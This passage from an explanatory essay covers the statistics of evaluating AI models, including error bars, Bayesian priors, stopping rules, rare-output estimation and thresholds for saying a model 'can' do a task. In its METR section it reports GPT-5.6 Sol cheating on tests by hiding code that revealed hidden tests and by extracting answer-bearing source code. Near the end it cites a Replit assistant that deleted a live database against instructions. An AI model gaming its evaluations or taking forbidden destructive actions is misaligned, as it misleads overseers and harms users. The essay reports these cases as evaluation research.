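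Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. A cluster is a group of related results, such as several answers to one prompt or several questions about one passage. The formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different results in the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled. In very small tests, however, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered errors were also unreliable.

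Whether to add prompts or samples depends on where the variation comes from. With n prompts and K samples of each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + variance between samples / K) / n.

In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, these two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. The table shows three ways to spend 1,000 answers.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error |
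|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |

For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are never worse than repeated ones, because repetition reduces only the variance between samples. But good prompts can take a lot of work to write, and some tests have only thirty prompts. In this example, going from one sample per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of samples cuts it by more than two thirds.

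Repeated samples are almost as useful as new prompts when the choice of prompt has little effect on the result. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, a study of ideas for alternative uses of plastic bottles, the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variance in their number. A tester who cares about the number of ideas can mostly resample the same prompt.

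More samples per question are also the better choice when the claim is about particular prompts. If a tester only wants to know how a model does on the thirty questions in her test, variation between questions doesn't add uncertainty. With 80 samples per question and evenly spread success rates, her standard error is about 0.8 points. If the thirty questions stand in for all questions of that kind, the same data give a standard error of 5.3 points.

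A test needs at least two samples of some prompts to separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per wording, so its figure for the effect of wording may include variation between runs and is only an upper limit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more questions, wordings and repetitions reduce random noise, but if every run uses the same temperature, they don't show how the score would change at another.

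### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over possible success rates, called the prior, and update it with the results. A common prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which gives each rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) makes every rate equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so three successes in ten turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(4, 8).

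The mean of this distribution is 4/12, or 33%, and its middle 95% runs from 11% to 61%, close to the Wilson interval. The distribution also gives the probability that p is above any given threshold. For a threshold of one half, that probability is 11%, so the claim that the model usually succeeds is probably false.

The prior matters most when every attempt fails. After ten failures, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1, 11), with an average rate of 8.3%. That seems high for a famous unsolved problem. A tester who expects most rates to be low might start from Beta(0.1, 1), which would give an average of 0.9% after the same ten failures. After three successes in ten attempts, the two priors give averages of 33% and 28%, which are proportionally much closer.

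Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply this method to whole tests. They give each question's success rate a Beta(1, 1) prior, update it with the model's answers to that question and average the results. This always ranks models in the same order as their ordinary average scores, but also measures the uncertainty. They recommend declaring a winner only when the models' intervals don't overlap.

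Small differences between models can take many samples to confirm. In one simulation, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on thirty questions. The better model came out ahead 84% of the time with 80 samples per question, and about 95% of the time with 199. Hariri and colleagues also ranked real models on four mathematics competitions. On one of them, the ranking by average score took about 44 samples per question to settle, and the ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70. But they defined the correct order as the ranking by average score after 80 samples, which favours the average. Models with equal averages can differ greatly on pass@k, so a pass@k ranking that differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

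The estimates themselves can be far off when there are few samples per question. If a model answers each of thirty questions once and gets them all wrong, the estimate for each question is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. The method then estimates an average success rate of 33%, with a standard deviation of only about 4 points. It treats each question separately, so failures on the other 29 don't lower the estimate for the thirtieth. Rankings are unaffected, since every model's score shifts by the same rule. One remedy is to estimate the model's general level and the difficulty of each question together, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST.

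Results from an older version of a model can be used as the prior for a new version. In another simulation by Hariri and colleagues, a small amount of old data improved the ranking when there were few new samples, but too much old data made the ranking worse once new results came in.

### Stopping at the first success

A tester who runs a model until it first succeeds, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts, will overestimate the success rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, the model will sometimes succeed on the first attempt, and she will report 100%. Other times it will need thirty attempts, and she will report about 3%. Her reports will average 26%. If the true rate is 1%, they will average 4.7%. She can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by continuing until the third success and reporting 2/(n − 1), where n is the total number of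 attempts.

The same problem arises if she keeps checking her interval and stops when it looks convincing. A model with p = 0.5 will eventually have an unusual run that pushes an ordinary 95% interval entirely above or below 50%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every point during the test, so she can stop at any time.

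Bayesian updating doesn't depend on the stopping rule. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, nine failures followed by a success give Beta(2, 10), whether the tester planned ten attempts or planned to stop at the first success. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this principle to justify ending a test once the estimate is precise enough, provided that the questions come in random order and the model doesn't change during the test. However, the estimates aren't right on average for every model. If a tester with this prior always stops at the first success, her estimates for a model whose true success rate is 10% average 27%. They are right on average only across models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

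### Rates too low to observe

A person with thousands of attempts may care about a success rate of one in 100,000. Ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. Splitting the task into milestones can reduce the number of runs needed. If an agent passes each of four milestones in one run out of ten, multiplying the rates gives an estimated success rate of one in 10,000 from forty runs. Phuong and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, but Højmark and colleagues found that its estimates can be too low.

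*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several other methods on tokens that a small model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect even one success by ordinary sampling.

Their first approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If a certain kind of prompt is drawn 10,000 times as often as it would be from the original distribution, each success on it counts as 1/10,000 of a success. Their second approach, activation extrapolation, needs no successes. One version splits the model's internal activity on each prompt into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into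 more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton could check this because they also ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. But their models had only one, two or four layers. The outputs were also single tokens chosen by greedy decoding, so the rates describe the share of prompts that produce a token, not how often repeated samples of one prompt succeed. Before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A tester facing an unknown rate wouldn't have those true rates.

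Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero. The paper also reports that treating dependent parts as independent tends to make estimates too high. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but regularly shift effort toward unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the rare result. They report better estimates than direct sampling on both small models and large modern ones. Such estimates get harder to check as the rate falls, because checking them takes enough ordinary samples to see the event.

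Other methods extrapolate from many prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the tested prompts most likely to produce a behaviour to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability above 10⁻⁶, one in 1,000 with probability above 10⁻⁵, and one in 10,000 with probability above 10⁻⁴. If the pattern continues, the prompt most likely to produce the behaviour out of a million will do so about 1% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for unseen prompts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as severe floods. These forecasts fail if the pattern doesn't continue beyond the tested prompts.

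Testers can also try to predict pass@k for a k larger than the number of runs they made, where the usual estimator is undefined. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates on many problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the prediction depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution, no matter how many problems are tested. With one run per problem, testers learn only the average success rate. If that is 40%, pass@2 is 40% for a model that solves the same problems every time and 64% for a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem. Two runs per problem would determine pass@2 but not pass@3, and so on. If a model has a 0.1% success rate on a problem, ten runs will all fail 99% of the time, so testers usually can't distinguish it from a problem the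 model never solves. But with 10,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve it.

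## How high must the success rate be before we say "can"?

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 samples from a model and finds that ten are correct. She knows that the model's success rate is close to 0.1%, but whether she says it can solve the problem depends on her threshold, the lowest success rate at which she is willing to say that a model can do a task. Philosophers have proposed thresholds from just above zero to near certainty, while test designers have had to choose particular numbers.

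### From any chance to near certainty

The existential analysis sets the lowest threshold. It holds that someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one possible situation that fits her circumstances and her own features, so any success rate above zero is enough. By this standard, Susie, the child who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, can clearly hit it on her next throw, though most people will disagree.

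A defender of the analysis could rule out abnormal situations and say that a hit would be abnormal for Susie. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, reply that people are able to do many abnormal things. Susie, who speaks English, can say "The world is everything that is the case". For a small child, saying this would be at least as abnormal as hitting the bullseye. The difference is that she would say it if she tried. For the same reason, a model's success rate at a task should count only its replies to people who ask for the task. Hardly any of a model's replies are sonnets, but that is irrelevant to whether it can write one.

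Malte Willer sets a higher threshold. On his view, which Mandelkern discusses, being able to do something means having a "good chance" of succeeding if one tries. Mandelkern uses the same argument against it as against control. Ludwig, a pianist, has a 20% chance of getting through Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata at an audition without a mistake. If a good chance means at least one half, the view implies that he certainly can't do it, yet people say there is a 20% chance that he can. Lowering the threshold does not help, because we can always imagine a performer with a lower success rate. Willer could answer that the threshold applies to general abilities, while this example concerns a single performance.

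Other philosophers think "can" requires near-certain success. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) observes that "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim when said beforehand, because it means that surfing the wave is within the speaker's control. Mandelkern and colleagues describe an ability as a guarantee, or near guarantee, of success when one tries. A user who hears that a model can fill in her tax return may well take "can" in this sense.

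A very high threshold makes "cannot" apply too easily. If "can" requires a 99% success rate and "cannot" is simply its negation, then a model that solves a problem 95% of the time cannot solve it. Mandelkern and colleagues find a related fault in the view that "can" requires success in every relevant situation. On that view, "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" would be true if she ate one in a single relevant situation, but the sentence describes a compulsion. Similarly, a 99% threshold implies that a model that reveals a password in one conversation in fifty cannot help revealing it.

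A tester can use separate thresholds for "can" and "cannot". Mandelkern and colleagues think that neither "Susie can hit the bullseye" nor "Susie can't hit the bullseye" is clearly true, because it is indeterminate what would happen if she tried. A tester can leave a similar gap between "can" and "cannot" without accepting that explanation. For example, the tester might say "can" when the success rate is above 90%, say "cannot" when it is below 1%, and give the rate itself when it is in between.

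Context also affects what people expect. If a sign says that a lift can carry 5,000 kg, we expect it to do so every time. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz imagines a lift that carries this load only when the air is between 0 and 1 °C. He thinks it is still true to say that this lift can carry the load, since the owner could cool the air, but not in a conversation where nobody is considering that. He also thinks that if people are discussing how far Ava can throw a dart, it may be true that she can hit every point on the wall, including the bullseye, however bad her aim is.

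Jaster's view that context sets the threshold fits how people talk, but a tester still has to find out what success rate her own context requires.

### Working out a threshold from the stakes

Vetter complained that the phrase "a suitable proportion" is uninformative, because nobody can say in general which proportion is suitable. One reply is that a proportion is suitable if it is high enough for what someone wants to do, and for some purposes we can calculate how high that is.

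Suppose a success is worth V, each attempt costs c, and a failure that nobody notices costs a further L. If the success rate is p, an attempt gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its average result is

pV − (1 − p)L − c.

This is above zero when

p > (c + L) / (V + L).

If people notice every failure and throw the bad result away, L is zero. The table shows the threshold for V = 100 and c = 1.

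| Cost of an undetected failure (L) | Success rate above which trying pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 50.5% |
| 900 | 90.1% |
| 9,900 | 99.0% |

A programmer whose tests catch every faulty program is in the first row. She can also keep trying until a program works, which takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p on average. This is less than V when p is above c/V, so the threshold is again 1%. A patient who acts on whatever dose the model gives her may be in the last row, and she can't try again.

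Checking the answers can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose L is 900 and a reviewer who costs 10 per attempt catches every failure. Each attempt then costs 11, and the threshold falls from 90% to 11%. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, the average loss from a failure is 90 and the threshold is (11 + 90) / (100 + 90), or about 53%. A small weakness in the checking can therefore matter more than a large difference between models.

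This explains why no single proportion suits every claim, but it doesn't define "can". If a success is worth 0.5 and an attempt costs 1, the formula gives a threshold of 200%, which no model could reach. Yet a model that always adds correctly can add, even if its sums are worth less than they cost. The formula is useful for deciding what advice to give, such as whether to tell someone that she can use the model for her job. Vetter could fairly say that her complaint still applies to anyone who offers the proportional account as a definition.

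A tester should set V, c and L, or at least the threshold, before she runs the test. If she chooses a purpose after seeing the results, she can justify almost any claim, because some values of L make a 2% success rate enough and others make 98% too low.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares using the model with doing nothing, but there is often another way to do the job. If a person could do it for a net gain of 50, the model is the better choice only if its average net gain is above 50, which raises the threshold to (c + L + 50) / (V + L). With V = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is 51% when people catch the failures (L = 0) and 95.1% when L = 900.

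The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the losses. If a company earns V from each success and its customers bear the losses from failures, then L = 0 for the company and its threshold is 1%. The customers' threshold may be 90%. Both thresholds are correct, so the claim that "the model can handle these requests" may suit the company's purposes but not the customers'.

Averages are not always the right measure either. Jaster points out that we usually don't rate a hedge fund manager who occasionally wins a fortune but mostly loses above one who earns a few per cent each time. Average results explain that judgement well, but they would not show the worst results, which may matter more when judging the emergency doctor in her other example.

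Finally, L is hard to estimate because some failures cause much larger losses than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as typical of agents: most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 undetected failures in 100 cause a loss of 1 and the other causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is about 101, which puts the threshold at about 51%. But a tester who looks at 50 failures has a 60% chance of seeing only the small losses. She would then set L at 1 and the threshold at 2%, however well she had measured p.

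### Questions that a pupil "can do"

Educational testers faced the same choice long before AI researchers did. They place pupils and questions on one scale. In the simplest model, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), the formula that Maia Polo and colleagues borrowed for prompt templates, with θ standing for the pupil's ability. This chance rises smoothly with ability, so no point on the scale separates pupils who can do the question from those who can't. Testers therefore choose a response probability, the chance of success at which they will say that pupils of a given ability can do the question.

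The required success rate differs between surveys. NAEP tests American pupils in school subjects, and PISA compares 15-year-olds across countries. The table also includes the American adult literacy surveys of 1992 and 2003. The last column shows how far ability must exceed difficulty, in the units of the formula.

| Survey | Response probability | Ability minus difficulty (θ − β) |
|---|---|---|
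| PISA | 62% | 0.49 |
| NAEP, written answers | 65% | 0.62 |
| Adult literacy, 2003 | 67% | 0.71 |
| NAEP, four-option questions | 74% | 1.05 |
| Adult literacy, 1992 | 80% | 1.39 |

Some of these odd numbers have reasons. NAEP's two values allow for guessing. A pupil who knows the answer 65% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random will be right 0.65 + 0.35 / 4 of the time, or about 74%. PISA divides its scale into levels and sets its response probability so that a pupil at the bottom of a level gets about half of that level's questions right. At 62%, such a pupil has a 62% chance on the level's easiest questions and about a 42% chance on its hardest, which averages to roughly half.

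For adult literacy, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended lowering the required success rate from 80% to 67%. With this change, more people count as able to do a task, although nobody reads any better. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and half of adults have at least an 80% chance of succeeding at a task. About three quarters of adults then have at least a 67% chance. Under the 80% rule, an adult who would succeed three times in four counts as unable to do the task.

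The published figures moved in the same direction. The 1992 survey originally put 21% of American adults in the lowest level for reading prose. When the government reported the 2003 results, it sorted the 1992 adults again using the new levels, and only 14% fell into the lowest one. The new response probability does not explain the whole difference, because officials also redrew the levels, reducing them from five to four. But a newspaper reader who compared the 21% with the 14% could easily have concluded that literacy had improved.

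These probabilities mean something slightly different from a model's success rate. Testers don't give a pupil the same question a hundred times, because she would remember it. A response probability of 67% means that about two thirds of people with the same estimated ability would succeed. Some of them might always succeed and others never, so the figure is more like a model's success rate pooled over many prompts than its rate on one prompt.

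### Half the time or four times in five

The best-known AI measure with a built-in success threshold is the time horizon, which METR (2026), a non-profit research group, estimates for leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that a five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to how long the model runs.

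METR fits a curve like the one in educational testing, but uses the time a task takes people instead of its difficulty. The curve gives the task length that matches any success rate, and METR usually publishes a horizon for 80% as well as 50%. In December 2025, using the version of its test current at the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

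If the curve has the same shape throughout, these two figures also determine the horizons at other success rates. The horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90% and about 7 seconds at 99%. Seven seconds is far outside the range of task lengths tested, so the 99% figure can't be used to predict how the model does on tasks that short. But the drop from five hours shows how strongly the claim "Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person five hours" depends on choosing a 50% success rate.

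Critics object that a model can meet a 50% threshold without being dependable, since few people would employ an assistant who failed half the time. Under the cost formula with V = 100 and c = 1, a 50% threshold suits a job in which the cost of an undetected failure, L, is 98, about as much as a success is worth. An 80% threshold suits a job in which L is 395. L is much lower than either figure for coding tasks with good tests, and may be much higher for unsupervised work with customers.

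There are still good reasons to compare models by their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. High thresholds are very sensitive to faults in the test. If 2% of the tasks have checks that reject correct solutions, even a perfect model scores 98% and so has no 99% horizon, while 50% horizons hardly change. A 99% horizon is also hard to estimate because failures are so rare at that length. A 50% horizon can therefore be a good measure of progress from one model to the next but a poor guide to which jobs a manager can hand over.

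The 50% is also an average over different tasks of similar length, so, as with models A and B, it doesn't show whether a model always succeeds on half of the five-hour tasks or succeeds half the time on each.

### One model with three horizons

Before comparing a success rate with a threshold, testers have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

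| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The three rules for scoring cheating can put a model on different sides of a threshold even for a single task. Suppose it solves the task honestly in four runs out of ten, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a threshold of 50%, the model can do the task under every rule except METR's usual one, which counts cheating as failure.

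Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend, because a model that reads the answer has not done the task. Counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids both problems and matches the philosophical test that excludes outputs not aimed at the task. But it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It can also overstate the model's success rate. If a model cheats in eight runs out of ten, succeeds honestly in one and fails honestly in one, its success rate on the two remaining runs is 50%, although it may have cheated mostly when it was about to fail.

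METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate with the same model. METR instead judged the model's abilities from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. The figure from METR's usual rule fits that conclusion, since according to Transformer it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

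### When a high success rate is not enough

The cost formula suggests that an unsupervised agent needs a very high success rate, but two agents with the same rate may still differ in how safe they are to use. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Someone reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect, as programmers do with coding assistants, but nobody reviews the work of an agent that issues refunds by itself. In the earlier example, the threshold was 11% with a perfect reviewer and 90.1% with none, so an agent with a 90% success rate falls just short of the threshold for working without review.

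Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four things besides the success rate. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike. Robustness is how much of its usual success rate an agent keeps when conditions change, such as when instructions are reworded or a tool stops responding. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety is how often the agent breaks the rules and how much harm that does.

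Predictability can make up for a success rate that is slightly too low. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, with V = 100, c = 1 and L = 900. Its average result is 90 − 90 − 1, a loss of 1 per task. If it warns its user of half its failures, and never of a success, the average loss from undetected failures falls to 45 and the agent gains 44 per task on average.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping its user decide which tasks to check. Calibration means that the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success.

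The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other, the customer-service test τ-bench, was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the other 24 contained errors. Over that period accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

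These measures supplement the success rate but can't replace it. An agent that fails at every task gets a perfect score for consistency, because its results never vary. The evidence also comes from only two tests, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken the rules.

Safety raises the problem of rare, costly failures again. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and calculate

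safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that does something as bad as possible in 1% of tasks. Frequency and severity are worth publishing separately so that readers can distinguish the two agents. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a condition that an agent must meet, because an average would hide a catastrophe that an otherwise well-behaved agent causes 1% of the time. As an example, they cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

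Older industries require far higher reliability against such failures than any AI test does. Rabanser and colleagues mention an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires the probability of dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000, and a target in American aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that an agent meets the industrial figure on a single kind of task would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure.

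### When one success is too many

The philosophers who devised UNIFORM, the program that picks every token at random, accept a lower success rate as showing that a model can do something harmful, such as producing hate speech, because a single success may be cause for concern.

Taken literally, this exception would bring back the existential analysis. UNIFORM will also write any given insult eventually, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens a particular insult of 20 tokens would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts on average. What should worry us is the number of harmful successes we can expect. Suppose people will make N attempts, each success does harm H, and a precaution that prevents all of it costs K. The precaution pays for itself when N × p × H is greater than K, so the threshold is

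p > K / (N × H).

With K = 1,000, N = 1,000 and H = 100, the threshold is 1%. If each success does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.01%. One harmful reply in a tester's first hundred samples then matters, because it suggests a rate near 1%, far above the threshold. If a single success does all the damage, as when someone obtains dangerous instructions that others can copy, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in N attempts.

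The attacker has a threshold too, and it may be higher than the defender's. A failed attempt to break into a computer network hurts the attacker when the defenders notice it. With V = 100, c = 1 and a success rate of 30%, an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker's loss from a failed attempt is less than about 41. An attacker who expects to be caught therefore needs a more reliable tool than one who can fail unnoticed and keep trying.

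The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that a model completed a network range in three of ten runs. A network range is a simulated computer network on which people practise attacks and defence. Whether this result makes "the model can break into networks" true depends on the threshold. The claim is true on the existential analysis and false on any view that requires near certainty. Three successes in ten are also compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so we can't tell from this result whether the model usually succeeds.

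These runs are enough for some purposes. A defender with a threshold of 1% can treat the model as able to complete this range, because even the bottom of that interval is well above 1%. A company that wants a model to test its own network might need a success rate of 90%, because it would wrongly feel safe whenever the model failed to find a way in. It can rule this model out, because even the top of the interval is below 90%. More runs would matter to someone whose threshold was 30%.
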